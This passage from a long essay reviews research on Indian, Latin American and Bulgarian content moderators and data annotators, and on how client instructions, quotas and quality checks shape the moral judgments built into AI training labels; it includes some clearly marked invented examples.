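Another moderator checked text and images. Her supervisor had told her to make sure that "none of the highlighted yellow words remained on the profile", and the researchers watched her delete flagged words without considering the context. Under that instruction, she would delete the word "queer" in the Manchester man's case whether he or a bully had written it. Someone who later found the deletion in a dataset might attribute it to prejudice against gay people, when she had deleted the word because it was highlighted. Context was often hard to recover anyway, because the software separated posts from the conversations they came from.

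Decisions of this kind could also mislead an automated system. If a company used them as training labels, the system would be trained as if a person had agreed with nearly all its flags, although nobody had really checked them. Chatterjee and colleagues don't report whether the platforms did this. The possibility matters more now that companies want to automate more moderation. APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* mentions reports from June 2026 that Meta plans to replace 90% of its content moderation with AI.

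There is strong evidence that time pressure led the audio moderator to avoid de-ranking, because she gave time as her reason and the researchers could count the steps. The evidence is weaker for moderators in general, since the study had no comparison group with a lower quota. A badly designed screen might produce the same behaviour in people with plenty of time. Chatterjee and colleagues recommend giving every enforcement action the same number of steps, which would help test the explanation. If moderators still avoided de-ranking when it took no longer than removal, it would probably be because they found the judgment itself difficult or unrewarding.

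### Private lists of violations

Kirit, an Indian moderator, described 80 to 90 pages of written guidelines to Sabrina Ahmad, whose *Don't Blame Your Indian Content Moderator* (2019) draws on a year of interviews at the Oxford Internet Institute. Moderators cannot consult that many pages in 19 seconds. Chatterjee and colleagues found that moderators instead develop a list of "dos and don'ts" over time, which may reduce the guidelines to a few violations that are easy to remember and ethically unambiguous.

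A list like this works well for a photograph of a beheading, but less well for rules with exceptions, because the exceptions are hard to remember and apply. "Remove slurs unless people use them about themselves, or quote them to condemn them" becomes "remove slurs". Moderators then treat the man in Manchester like someone shouting at him in the street. The list can also leave out violations that depend on context. A message saying "I saw your daughter at the bus stop again" contains no banned word and no blood, so a moderator working from memory might approve it, even if the full guidelines would have led her to see a threat. Relying on the list can therefore make moderation both too strict and too lenient, and the University of Queensland reports both kinds of error.

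Time pressure simplifies how the moderator applies both the client's rules and her own morality. She uses her own sense of right and wrong to decide which violations are obvious enough to memorise, and perhaps rarely after that. She may have subtle views about when an insult between friends is cruel, but the list she memorises is too simple to capture them. Her labels would then make her moral thinking look cruder than it is.

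Managers also change moderators' lists of "don'ts". Privacy International's *Content moderators struggle with working conditions*, a summary of the Guardian's 2023 reporting from Hyderabad, mentions that managers told moderators to leave up material they would rather have removed, such as animal killings. A moderator who had put cruelty to animals among her "don'ts" would have to take it off the list, however she felt about it. Roberts described the same pattern, in which company rules override personal morality.

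Researchers could learn a lot by comparing these lists from people on the same project. Entries that everyone shared would probably come from trainers, auditors or the guidelines. Entries that only one or two people listed would be better evidence of personal judgment, especially if those people could explain why the violation seemed so obvious to them.

### Between California and the team leader

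The managers who enforce moderation rules in India usually didn't write them. Sana Ahmad, a researcher at the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, studied this division of authority through fieldwork between January and April 2019. *Who moderates my social media?* (Ahmad, 2023) draws on 35 interviews, including nine with moderators and six with managers at the Indian companies that employ them. The rest were mostly with trade unions and civil society groups. No international social media company took part, so her account of those companies comes largely from people who work for them indirectly.

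Under service-level agreements, the contracts between platforms and Indian suppliers, platforms handle training, content policy and usually the software or the standards it must meet. Suppliers handle wages, leave and workplace conflicts. The agreements measure work by quantity and time, so a supplier can discipline a moderator for applying a bad rule too slowly, but it has no power under them to improve the rule.

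How much a moderator can decide varies by contract. Some can delete a post and ban the user. Others only tag the post with the policy it may have broken, and a team leader or quality analyst may make the final decision. Moderators who only tag posts still interpret them, since labeling the Manchester profile "hate speech" or "impersonation" could determine what happens to it. But they don't choose the penalty and may never learn what it was, so they might be the wrong people for a researcher to interview about a removal.

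Moderators could escalate serious cases. A moderator quoted in Ahmad (2019), *Within and Without*, had worked on live streaming and could send videos of suicide attempts to an office in California, which would notify local intelligence within 24 hours. Reuters found a similar arrangement in Hyderabad, where Facebook's policy was to alert a specially trained team. The moderators said they kept watching the feed after raising the alarm. Their judgment that somebody needed help started the process, but other people decided what to do.

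The Indian moderators in Sana Ahmad's study had more reason to keep quiet about rules they disliked than Breen did at MegaTech. A moderator who missed targets first got a warning, then was moved to simpler work, and eventually lost the job. The notice period was one to three months, without the usual wages. Freelancers had even less protection. Chatterjee and colleagues quote a message telling members of a work group who couldn't complete the targets that "you may leave". Many moderators are recent graduates who hope the job will lead to something better, and Chatterjee told the University of Queensland that India's employment crisis makes complaints unlikely.

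Most of the moderators Sana Ahmad met tried to adapt to distressing content rather than openly resist. Some said their work was necessary to protect the world from harmful material. Their managers said the same, so this justification was at least partly the company's, though a moderator could sincerely believe it.

### Culture or unclear policy

American colleagues have sometimes blamed culture for Indian moderators' mistakes. "Samantha", who worked in moderation at a major video streaming platform, told Sabrina Ahmad that her company had removed its India team. She said cultural norms were different and people in India would consider some videos too sexual even when the woman in them had "got her clothes on".

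Sabrina Ahmad, who is not connected to Sana Ahmad's research project, thinks culture is usually a scapegoat for confusing policies. She points out that American moderators struggle with the same policies, and that Facebook's reviewers often make different decisions about hate speech. She argues that critics blame Indian reviewers' mistakes on India, even though they blame reviewers' mistakes in general on complicated guidelines or poor training. She also describes training meant to close any cultural gap. "Aditya", an executive at an Indian moderation firm, said that new staff had three weeks of training, including lessons on the client's country, before they joined a live project.

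Sabrina Ahmad's charge of a double standard seems fair, but her evidence doesn't settle what caused the errors. Aditya had a commercial interest in describing the training as thorough, and Chatterjee's moderators described theirs as vague. Ahmad concedes that training was sometimes insufficient for sexual content, the kind Samantha complained about. If Americans also disagree about hate speech, that shows the policy is hard to apply, but it doesn't show that Indian and American moderators make the same mistakes about dancing. Samantha's evidence also has a weakness, since she spoke for the side that ended the arrangement and we don't hear from anyone on the team it dropped.

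An unclear rule should by itself make some moderators too strict and others too lenient. Samantha described a team that was consistently too strict about women's bodies, which fits a difference in norms better. However, a supplier that punishes missed violations more harshly than wrongful removals would make all moderators stricter, whatever they thought of the videos. If that explains the errors, American moderators working under the same penalties should also be too strict.

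Some of the standard examples don't bear on moral norms. A former YouTube moderator in the United States recalled that the Indian team had allowed a video of schoolboys fighting, although YouTube banned footage of minors fighting. The Indian moderators had taken the boys for adults, so they may have fully agreed with the rule and simply misjudged an age. The bikini photographs that Indian moderators removed are more relevant, but it matters what the guidelines said. If the guidelines expressly permitted bikinis, unclear wording is a poor explanation for the removals. If they only banned "sexually suggestive" pictures, the moderators had to supply their own standard, which their upbringing probably influenced.

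Culture and unclear policy can therefore both contribute to the same mistake, and rewriting the rule would show how much each matters. Suppose Indian and American moderators, with the same quota and penalties, review the same permitted dance videos. Under a ban on "sexually suggestive" content, the Indians wrongly remove 20% and the Americans 8%. The client then lists the forbidden gestures and states that clothed dancing is otherwise allowed. If both groups now remove about 4%, the vague rule had let a difference in norms affect the labels, and the client could have fixed the problem without dismissing anyone. If the Indians still remove 16%, the vague rule was not their main difficulty. Researchers could then ask them what the new rule permits. Those who answer correctly but still remove the videos are probably following their own norms, while those who answer wrongly need better training.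 If both groups had removed 20% under the original rule, there would have been no cultural difference to explain.

A fair test would also compare Indians with each other. A graduate from Delhi and one from a village in Jharkhand may disagree about a dance video as much as either disagrees with an American. If so, "Indian culture" would explain little about how moderators judge content, even if their upbringing explained a lot.

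Platforms already have some of the evidence needed to distinguish confusing rules from rules that clash with local norms. Ellen Silver, then a Facebook vice president, told Reuters that the company tracked handling time partly to see whether its policies were clear enough. A confusing rule should slow moderators down at every site, while a clash with local norms might slow them down at only one. But Chatterjee's findings suggest that handling times should be read with caution, because moderators who skip difficult items or delete highlighted words can make a confusing rule look quick and easy to apply.

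### Numbness and judgment

Exposure can also change how moderators react to what they see, as it did for a woman in *The Cleaners*. In February 2026 the Guardian interviewed Indian women who review explicit material to train AI systems, and Siasat summarised the interviews in *The Indian women who watch Internet’s worst content so AI can moderate*. Monsumi Murmu, a 26-year-old who works from her village in Jharkhand, sees at least 800 images and videos of violence and sexual abuse a day. She couldn't sleep for the first few months. Later the images stopped shocking her: "In the end, you don't feel disturbed – you feel blank." The sociologist Milagros Miceli told the newspaper that emotional numbing is a key feature of the work.

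Emotional blankness does not necessarily make labels less accurate. In *Commercial Content Moderation (CCM)*, a doctoral thesis on moderators at Indian outsourcing firms, Kataria (2026) finds that moderators repeatedly exposed to disturbing but simple content get used to it and perform steadily, while complex or unfamiliar content overloads them and makes them perform worse. Kataria, who works for the outsourcing company Wipro, argues that habituation saves mental effort. This is plausible for violations on a private list, since a moderator doesn't need to feel horror to recognise a beheading. But disgust and pity can also alert her to cruelty that no rule mentions. If those feelings fade, she may score just as well on familiar posts but miss the new kinds of abuse that human moderators are supposed to catch.

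Exposure can also leave a moderator more sensitive. Raina Singh, whom the Guardian also interviewed, took a data annotation job in Uttar Pradesh that began with scam messages. Her employer later moved her to removing child sexual abuse material, and when she complained, her manager told her it was "God's work". She then sorted pornography for hours on end, and said "the idea of sex started to disgust me". Her disgust might have led her to label more pictures as violations, or she might have applied the same categories while feeling much worse. Only a comparison of her early and late labels could show which.

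## Annotation centres in India, Argentina and Bulgaria

*Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, 2020) examines the people who instruct and check annotators, whereas research on bias in labelled data has often looked for its source in the annotators themselves. It concludes that the client's interpretation usually prevails over the worker's, and later research in Latin America and India mostly supports this. These studies are the strongest evidence that labels reflect the client's view, although many of the workers were labelling cars, roads and shopping, which seldom call for a moral judgment.

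### How the client's categories reach the annotator

Miceli and her colleagues visited two firms in mid-2019. The one in Buenos Aires employed about 200 people, mainly young and from very poor neighbourhoods, and paid them $1.70 an hour, the legal minimum. The one in Sofia gave piecework to about 60 refugees and migrants from the Middle East. The researchers shadowed annotators, joined in some of the work and held 24 interviews. Some were with managers in Iraq, Kenya and India or with staff of a Berlin company that uses labelled images.

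In one project in Sofia, annotators labelled photographs of damaged cars that a Spanish client had collected. The client supplied the software and step-by-step instructions with example pictures. Annotators picked the damaged part from a list, outlined the damage, and classified its type and severity. Eva, the firm's founder, explained the instructions in English, and Ali, an annotator who also ran the project, translated them into Arabic. When people's labels visibly differed, Ali called them into the office for what Eva described as "alignment meetings". She said the goal was "the standardization of everyone's understanding".

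Ali did not know what the labels were for and said he didn't ask. Eva believed insurers would use the finished product to process claims. If she was right, a severity label could affect how much an insurer pays a driver, but Ali had no reason to think about the driver.

Miceli and colleagues found that annotators at both firms settled doubts more often by referring them up the hierarchy than by discussing them with each other. In Buenos Aires, a reviewer named Elisabeth took annotators' questions to the team leader. If the leader couldn't answer, they asked the quality analysts, and then the client. On an earlier project, Elisabeth had been entirely sure of her interpretation until the client rejected it. She concluded that she "had been wrong all along" rather than that the client saw the data differently.

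The Buenos Aires firm once had to classify data without categories from the client. A large local company sent several firms the same footage of a petrol station and asked them to count and classify the vehicles, planning to hire whichever firm did best. The annotators began with cars, buses, trucks, motorcycles and vans. Then they added pick-ups and SUVs, and wondered whether ambulances needed their own category. Nobody could tell them, and Elisabeth said they weren't used to such ambiguity. Nati, a quality analyst, explained that they tried to guess "what the client would value the most". They had more freedom than usual to choose the categories, but it is understandable that they tried to anticipate the client's preferences, because a contract depended on it.

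Miceli and colleagues explain this behaviour with the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's idea of symbolic power, the authority to impose meanings that people accept as natural. In their view, annotators took for granted that the categories were correct and that the client was entitled to set them. When the researchers asked people at the firms what quality meant, they all described it in much the same way, as doing what the client expects.

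### Instructions about hate speech

Miceli and Posada continued this research at what appears to be the same Argentine firm and on three online platforms where Venezuelans worked from home. Some of the instructions they collected covered racism, sexual content and hate speech, so their study provides more evidence about moral judgment than the car project does.

Gonzalo, who worked for one of the platforms, had to label hateful posts on social media. The instructions gave simple examples, but the real posts were harder, and he had to work out from the context what counted as hate. If the client disagreed, his answer was treated as wrong. He said the client would not regard "kick the latinos out" as hateful, but that a Latino would read it differently. The example is odd because many of the platform's tasks defined hate speech by the groups that United States law protects, and that law covers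 national origin. Gonzalo may have misunderstood the rule, or the client may have applied it badly. Either way, he had a good reason to label a post harmless even when he could recognise it as an insult to people like himself.

Another task asked workers whether images were racist. Miceli and Posada saw one that showed cartoon figures in Jewish skullcaps inside an oven, with a caption joking that the doors now worked. They considered it plainly antisemitic, but the client had told workers not to count such content as racist. The client may have meant to deal with antisemitism under another heading. Either way, under the instructions, a worker who understood the joke and was appalled by it was supposed to give the same label as one who missed the reference.

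Workers on these platforms were in a weak position to argue. They earned about $20 a week on average, while by their account the Venezuelan minimum wage was about $1 a month. The platforms paid out only after a worker had earned between $5 and $12, and anyone they banned before then lost the money. One set of instructions included the line "We value your individual opinion", followed by a warning that people who gave low-quality responses would lose their access and pay. Carolina, another platform worker, said she couldn't choose between tasks because so few were available in Venezuela.

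Workers at the Argentine firm could at least raise concerns with a manager. For a project on detecting forged identity documents, the firm asked them to photograph their own and their relatives' identity documents and then make fake versions, which made some of them uneasy. A manager said it was the managers' job to "convince them" that nobody would use the documents for anything bad, without revealing much about the client's plans, because the firm had signed a nondisclosure agreement. The managers therefore answered what was partly a moral question about the project with reassurance.

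### Corrections that count as errors

An annotator could agree to follow the client's rules and still interpret them in her own way, though quality checks make this harder. For *Making Data Work Count*, Chandhiramowuli, Taylor and colleagues (2023) studied two Indian centres affiliated with one company, with its permission. The lead author spent 160 hours there in the summer of 2022, sitting beside annotators as they worked. Some annotators compared products from online shops. Others watched video from shops without tills and corrected the bill when the automated system couldn't tell what a customer had taken.

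When a quality checker changed an annotator's verdict, the firm logged the original verdict as the annotator's error. It used these errors to calculate an accuracy rate, which it combined with productivity and a "goodwill" score to grade each person from 1 to 4. The goodwill score covered how compliant and flexible people were, whether they helped colleagues, and how often they took unplanned leave. The system had no way to record that the annotator and the checker both had a reasonable case.

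Annotators also had little time to develop a case. On one project, the team leader expected at least 25 items an hour and told annotators they could leave for lunch only if they had met that target. Teams set such targets by trying out a new task and proposing a rate to the client, who could ask for more. A senior team leader recalled proposing 50 items an hour to a client who wanted 60 or 70.

This system affected which items got a label. An annotator called Teju had to decide whether two products matched, but couldn't tell whether the first was a film or a video game. She asked her colleagues, but none was sure. One of them, Ram, advised her to skip the item, because if their accuracy dropped, the managers would "call for a meeting and lecture us". Chandhiramowuli and colleagues point out that the client was paying for human judgment because its software couldn't resolve such cases.

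On the Venezuelan platforms, software checked workers' answers against labels already on file and, according to workers, against the most common answer among their peers. It also showed people the same item again later and treated a changed answer as spam. Repeating items is a sensible check, but penalising changed answers treats a worker who has reconsidered a borderline joke as if they were cheating.

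*The Problems with Proxies* (Rothschild, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 52 clients who post tasks on platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. These clients used entry requirements and trial tasks to select workers, and further checks to decide which data to trust. Rothschild and colleagues argue that such measures fail basic tests of reliability and validity, so they may not capture the quality they are meant to. A high accuracy score may reflect either careful judgment or skill at predicting the checker's answers.

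### What annotators hoped for and what they knew

For *Whose AI Dream?* (2022), Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan interviewed 25 Indian annotators, ten industry experts and twelve engineers and other specialists who relied on labelled data. More than half of the annotators had seen the job as a first step towards becoming an AI engineer. All had degrees in engineering or technology, and firms had tested their programming skills at interview. None needed to write code at work. Only one had moved into data science, thanks to online courses.

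Orientation usually took two weeks and covered the software and the labelling techniques. Trainers said little about AI or how it would use the labels. Most of the annotators knew they were helping to build driverless cars, and many were proud of it. But an annotator can know that a picture will help train a car without knowing why the client wants one distinction rather than another.

A client rejected one annotator's labelling of grass beside a road because he had not separated dry grass from gravel. The original guidelines did not include this distinction, and it was hard to see in some pictures. The annotator also thought it was sometimes pointless, because the car would keep 30 centimetres away from any object it detected and so would never reach grass or gravel behind a fence. His superiors dismissed his objection as laziness. He may have been wrong, since the client could have wanted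 the distinction for some other purpose, but nobody seems to have explained it to him. Only one annotator in the study described a client adopting a suggestion, which was to add a magnifying-glass icon to the software.

Wang and colleagues describe three rounds of checking. A quality analyst checked every attribute in every file, a senior analyst or team leader checked a random sample, and the project manager did a final check. About 98% of the labels were correct by the firms' standards when they went to the client. One annotator's target rose over several weeks from 30 images a day to 65, while a quality analyst had to check 250. In an eight-hour day, the annotator would have had about seven minutes per image and the analyst less than two. Checking an image takes less time than labelling it, but this pace would have left the analyst little time to consider why a colleague might have seen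 an image differently.

Annotators typically became quality analysts after about six months. Firms probably promote the annotators whose labels best match the analysts' own, so each new group of analysts would already have learned to see the data the client's way. Most of the engineers who received the labels had little idea who had made them. Only one of their companies told annotators how their work had improved the model.

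### An illustrative example: a man, a boy and a busy road

This case is invented, but its steps resemble those in the research. A client wants software that detects violence in street-camera footage, and hires an Indian centre to label stills "aggression" or "no aggression". The guidelines define aggression as one person using force on another. In one still, a man at the edge of a busy road is gripping a boy by the arm.

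The annotator thinks the man in the still is pulling the boy away from the traffic. She shows the still to a colleague, who thinks the man is about to hit him. At 50 stills an hour, she has 72 seconds for each, and she chooses "no aggression". The quality analyst applies the definition literally and changes the label, which puts an error on the annotator's record. She complains to her team leader, who passes the question to a manager, who asks the client.

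The client replies two days later that any forceful grip counts, because it would rather have security guards look at some harmless scenes than miss an assault. This is a moral choice as well as a commercial one, since innocent fathers will sometimes have to explain themselves to a guard. The manager tells the annotators the rule without giving the reason. Before the rule, perhaps 12 of the 20 annotators would have labelled the still "aggression". After the next team meeting, all 20 do. The client's engineers see perfect agreement and can't tell that eight of the annotators still don't think the still shows aggression.

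A week later the annotator gets a still of a woman holding up a drunk friend. It is unclear whether this counts as a forceful grip under the new rule, so she has to interpret the rule, and she may well decide by asking whether the woman is doing any harm. She could also skip the picture. Suppose five in every hundred stills are this unclear, and she has a 60% chance of matching the analyst on each. If she labels all hundred and gets the clear ones right, she will make two errors on average, for an accuracy of 98%. If she skips the five unclear ones, her accuracy is 100%, but the client gets no human opinion on the stills where it would have been most useful.

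### How far the client's control extends

Much of this work required little moral judgement. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that most of their annotators worked on self-driving cars. Such work provides little evidence about conscience, since somebody who accepts the client's distinction between a van and a truck might still resist if the client called a cruel joke harmless. The Sofia firm also sorted faces by sex, age and ethnicity, and workers' own views may matter more in that task.

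Even road scenes can raise moral questions. One client of a Venezuelan platform had a label for pedestrians sitting on the ground or on a bench, and only later added one for people lying down. Miceli and Posada think the client had overlooked that some people sleep on the street. A worker in Caracas might have noticed the gap at once, but the platform gave workers no way to tell the client.

The Argentine workers' usual reason for deferring to the client was that it knew what system it was developing and how it would sell it. This is often a good reason, for example when the task is to label types of vehicle. Annotators also told Miceli and colleagues that clear instructions and fewer categories made their work easier. But knowing what a product needs doesn't give a client any special insight into whether a sentence is hateful, so it is a poor reason to defer when the task is to label insults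 to Latinos.

It is also unclear what evidence would count against the claim that clients impose meaning. Annotators in Sofia found the labels self-evident and the work easy. Miceli and colleagues take this as a sign that the annotators had come to see the client's arbitrary categories as natural. But people also find a label self-evident when they agree with it, and if both objections and the absence of objections support the theory, no interview could refute it. Many of the Sofia annotators also spoke limited English, and the researchers admit that some oversimplified their answers. A better test would have new annotators label a set of pictures before and after seeing the guidelines. Labels that changed would show the client's influence, and the rest would have to come from somewhere else, perhaps from a view that worker and client already shared.

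Miceli and colleagues chose companies with clear hierarchies, which may have made control from above look more complete than it usually is. They expected decisions to be easier to trace there, and they expected tensions over power to be more prominent among vulnerable workers. The studies are also not fully independent. The two from Latin America and Bulgaria share an author and some interviews, and the two from India share an author. Still, the two studies from India used different methods, mainly observation in one and interviews in the other, and both found that clients had the final say.

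They also found that annotators in the Indian centres constantly consulted the person at the next desk, which fits the theory less well. Miceli and colleagues saw annotators send their doubts up the hierarchy. When an adult and three children went through a shop pulling things off the shelves, three or four annotators worked on the bill together, each following one child on the video. A label that colleagues agree on may reflect a shared local interpretation, and it goes into the dataset if no checker changes it.

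Workers also have to guess what the client wants, as Nati's team did at the petrol station and Venezuelan workers did when they wrote guides in Spanish to help each other avoid bans. They can guess wrong, and if the software rewards the most common answer, a wrong guess can spread through a whole group and earn everyone a high score. The labels would then reflect what the workers think an American company finds offensive, rather than the client's view or their own.

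In *Discipline and Label*, Smart, Wang and colleagues (2024) agree that clients impose categories through their instructions, but reject the assumption that annotators are interchangeable. Most subjects in psychology experiments come from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. In data work the imbalance may be reversed, since people from poorer countries label a great deal of material from rich ones. Smart and colleagues suggest that this could produce an "inverse WEIRD" effect, in which the annotators' own cultures influence how models interpret Western life.

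Smart and colleagues' argument is theoretical, but they cite an experiment by Sap and colleagues that supports part of it. Annotators tended to rate posts that resembled Black American English as more toxic. Smart and colleagues report that this bias disappeared when the researchers told annotators that a post resembled that dialect. The annotators may have understood the posts better, or they may have wanted to avoid looking racist. Either way, their own reading of the posts had been affecting the labels until the researchers gave them a reason to reconsider.

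## Data workers labelling gender, race and other identities

The annotators whom Miceli and colleagues observed usually referred their doubts to their superiors, but workers do this only when they notice a doubt. Words such as "woman", "Asian" or "casual clothes" may seem too obvious for workers to ask about or for clients to define. *How Data Workers Shape Datasets* (2025), published in the Proceedings of the ACM on Human-Computer Interaction, finds that workers' decisions about such words depend on their positionality, meaning how their social position and experience shape what they notice and how they judge it.

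### How the researchers reached the workers

Morgan Klaus Scheuerman led the study, and Jed Brubaker of the University of Colorado Boulder was a co-author. The researchers interviewed and observed freelancers and BPO employees who collect and annotate images for computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets pictures and video.

*In the Walled Garden* (Scheuerman, 2024) describes fieldwork that appears to include this study. Scheuerman hoped to meet annotators who worked under contract for a large technology company. Colleagues inside the company asked its data teams and lawyers, who replied that the annotators' contracts ruled out contacting them individually or collecting information about them, including their race and gender. Scheuerman turned instead to a data production company, after slowly building a relationship with its chief executive, and advertised on Upwork for freelancers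 who had annotated data for private companies. Across three studies of the industry, Scheuerman spoke to 86 people and spent more than 400 hours interviewing and observing.

These two routes have different weaknesses. Employees may be careful about what they tell a visitor whom the chief executive let in, and Scheuerman was also helping the company develop training for its workers. The freelancers had no manager nearby, but nondisclosure agreements prevented them from naming their clients, so a researcher could hear what a freelancer thought an instruction meant but couldn't ask the client who wrote it. The data production company introduced Scheuerman to some of its clients, which made it easier to compare workers' and clients' accounts there.

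### What happens when an instruction leaves a category undefined

According to *How Data Workers Shape Datasets*, clients often treat data workers like computers and expect them to label people quickly and objectively. A client who thinks a person's race is visible in a photograph considers "label the person's race" a complete instruction. But the worker still has to decide which features count and where one race ends and another begins. She uses the categories she uses at home. Because they are familiar, she may not realise she has made a choice, and a supervisor who grew up in the same city may not realise it either.

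The following three cases are invented to show the steps.

A client offers the options "Black", "White", "Asian" and "Other", without definitions. A freelancer in Salvador, Brazil, gets a photograph of a woman with light brown skin and tightly curled hair. She would call the woman *parda*, the Brazilian census term for people of mixed ancestry. That isn't an option, so she chooses "Other". An American might have chosen "Black", because Americans have historically counted people with any known African ancestry as Black. If the client later uses the photographs to check whether its face recognition works as well for Black women as for White women, the check won't include this photograph.

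In the second case, an online clothes shop wants its pictures labelled "revealing" or "not revealing". An annotator in Chennai sees a middle-aged woman in a sari, with a hand's breadth of bare waist, and chooses "not revealing". The next picture shows a teenager in jeans and a crop top with the same amount of bare skin, and she chooses "revealing". She is working carefully, but she takes "revealing" to mean something closer to "indecent" than to "showing skin". Her mother wears a sari to the temple, so the sari doesn't seem indecent to her. The dataset now contains a distinction between the two garments that the client never asked for.

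The third client wants each person labelled "male" or "female". An annotator in Mumbai sees a person in a sari who has broad shoulders and a trace of stubble, and recognises a hijra, a member of a South Asian community that many Indians regard as neither men nor women. Indian law has recognised a third gender since 2014, but the client doesn't offer that option. The guidelines don't explain whether to go by the body, the clothes or what the person would say if asked. The annotator chooses "female" because she thinks "male" would be an insult, while her colleague chooses "male" because of the stubble.

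Only some of this is moral interpretation. The freelancer in Salvador was classifying. Her label could contribute to an unfair product, but she didn't ask herself what was right or decent when she chose it. The annotator in Chennai made a moral judgment, even if it took her two seconds. Whether the Mumbai case counts depends on the annotator's reasons. She chose "female" out of respect, but somebody who looked only at the sari would have chosen the same label without any moral thought.

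Gender labels probably matter morally to the people who receive them. The University of Colorado Boulder's *Identity + Algorithms* page summarises interviews that Hamidi, Scheuerman and Branham held with 13 transgender people, three of whom designed technology, about software that infers gender from images, video or audio. The interviewees' attitudes were overwhelmingly negative. They worried about the harm of being misgendered and doubted that software could recognise something so subjective. An annotator with one photograph faces a similar problem, since the picture doesn't show how the person identifies.

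*How Data Workers Shape Datasets* points out that workers also make such choices when they collect images. Suppose a client orders 500 photographs of "professional women" from a freelancer in Lagos. He photographs women in suits in the business district but leaves out the women who run substantial trading businesses in the market, because to him "professional" means an office job. This is harder to correct than a bad label, because a client who later adopts a broader definition can have the existing pictures relabelled but would need new ones to include the traders.

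### Biased compared with what?

The study finds that social biases can result when client instructions don't explicitly address positionality. It also describes a wide gap between what workers see and what clients expect, which makes "bias" hard to define. The annotator in Chennai broke no rule, because there was none about saris. Her labels are biased compared with the client's unstated expectation, which also came from somebody's upbringing.

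*Safe from the Start* (Rothschild, 2025), a dissertation on data workers' perspectives, argues that what people call bias is really perspective, which nobody can remove from human judgments but which workers and clients can explain and account for. Rothschild blames the working conditions and directives that clients set, and objects to treating workers as the source of the problem. This is compatible with the 2025 study, because leaving a category undefined is also something the client does.

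Still, not every worker's assumption is a perspective worth keeping. An annotator might label dark-skinned women "unprofessional" more often than light-skinned women in the same clothes. It would be useful to know where she learned this, but the labels would still be prejudiced and the client should not train a model on them. The Chennai labels are different, because people can reasonably disagree about whether a bare waist is revealing.

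### Instructions that acknowledge positionality

*How Data Workers Shape Datasets* proposes "positional (il)legibility" as an alternative to the positivist way of reducing bias, which assumes that each picture has one correct label and that better measurement will reveal it. Clients and workers would instead accept that people always classify from some social position, and would try to make that position legible to others. The brackets presumably indicate that some of it will stay hidden.

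Other researchers have suggested doing some of this after the labelling. Miceli, Hanna and colleagues argue in *Documenting Computer Vision Datasets* (2021) that people who document a dataset should first reflect together on the social and intellectual factors that shaped their work. They drew on fieldwork at two data processing companies and thirty interviews. Rothschild built a spreadsheet add-on that would help, called Datum Fieldnotes, which logs changes to each cell and lets workers attach notes. The annotator in Chennai could write "everyday clothing here" beside the sari, and an engineer in another country might then understand why two pictures with the same amount of skin have different labels.

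The next annotator won't know what to do from notes alone, however, so the client will probably want to change the instructions too. The obvious change is a stricter rule. Suppose the clothes shop defines "revealing" as showing any bare skin between the ribs and the hips. Annotators everywhere can now apply the label consistently, but it covers nearly every sari and leaves out skintight dresses. If the shop hides revealing pictures from customers under 16, a girl in Chennai won't be able to see the clothes her grandmother wears. The label now reflects the client's idea of decency instead of the annotator's, or perhaps just whatever the client found easiest to define.

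An instruction that followed the proposal more closely might read: "Label a picture revealing if most of our customers in Chennai would think so. If you disagree with them, add a note." The annotator would then know whose standard to use and could record her own. But she would have to predict other people's opinions, as the moderators in Manila did, and a young Christian office worker may be wrong about what older Hindu or Muslim customers think. The client has also chosen to count customers' opinions rather than those of the women in the pictures. Any wording involves a choice of this kind, but the client can at least state it.

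The quality checks would also have to change. Miceli and Posada met workers who could lose their accounts over a poor answer, and workers in that position would be sensible to ignore an invitation to disagree. The client could instead ask workers to consider their own position before labelling, as *Label from Somewhere* (2026) did with 30 crowdworkers. But honest reflection would be just as risky for workers if their pay depended on matching a reference answer.

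Even if a stricter rule only swaps one assumption for another, it has an advantage over an undefined category because people can read it and object to it. A customer or journalist could point out that the shop's definition of "revealing" covers almost every sari, whereas "revealing: yes or no" gives them nothing to criticise until the product goes wrong.

ImageNet, an influential image dataset in computer vision, took its categories from WordNet, a database of English words, and workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk applied them to images. As Rothschild recounts, Prabhu and Birhane later showed that the categories included offensive and pornographic terms. The designers had supplied these labels, so more careful annotation would not have helped. Rothschild asks whether the workers came across the terms and could have warned the designers, and argues that clients should treat data workers as auditors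 of the dataset. This would mean giving workers a way to report bad categories and paying them for the time it takes.

Sometimes it is better to drop the label. Scheuerman notes that Google, and soon other companies, began removing gender labels from their vision models after academics criticised the labels for excluding trans and non-binary people. Without a gender label, the annotator in Mumbai wouldn't have to guess. But without any gender or race labels, a company will find it hard to check whether its system makes more mistakes about women or Black people than about other people. Collectors who meet the people they photograph could ask them how they identify and whether they are willing to have it recorded. This would settle the Mumbai case better than any rule about stubble. Asking wouldn't help with "revealing", which is a judgment about a picture rather than a fact about the person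 in it.

Clients who wanted to know how workers' positions affected the labels would also need information about the workers. The contracts that kept Scheuerman away from one company's annotators barred collecting it. Under such contracts, a company could not compare the labels of its male and female annotators. There are still decent reasons to protect workers' privacy, since an annotator may not want her employer to know her religion.

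### Effects on trained models

The 2025 study is good evidence that workers' positionality affects what they put into datasets, but its interviews and observation can't measure how much this changes a trained model. In *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity*, Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues observe that the data available for training and evaluation determine what facial analysis can do. Some effect is therefore likely, but its size could vary greatly between categories.

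Suppose the clothes shop has 100,000 pictures, of which 2,000 show crop tops. A team in Chennai labels 80% of the crop tops revealing, a team in Chicago labels 30% revealing, and the teams agree about everything else. They disagree on 1,000 pictures, or 1% of the total. Models trained on the two sets of labels might therefore score almost the same on an overall accuracy test, yet treat crop tops very differently. A useful experiment would train a model on each team's labels and compare the models on crop tops and saris separately.

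Researchers can also start from a finished dataset or model. For *NLPositionality* (2023), a study of language datasets and models, volunteers from around the world relabelled part of existing datasets under instructions similar to the original ones and reported their demographic details. The researchers then compared each group's answers with those of the datasets and models. A version for images could show whether a model labels clothes as "revealing" more like people in Chennai or people in Chicago. It could not show why, since the original annotators, the client's definition and the choice of pictures could all produce the same resemblance. The paper also acknowledges that demographic groups are a limited proxy for positionality. Two women of the same age and nationality may disagree about whether a crop top is revealing, for example because one has a teenage daughter.

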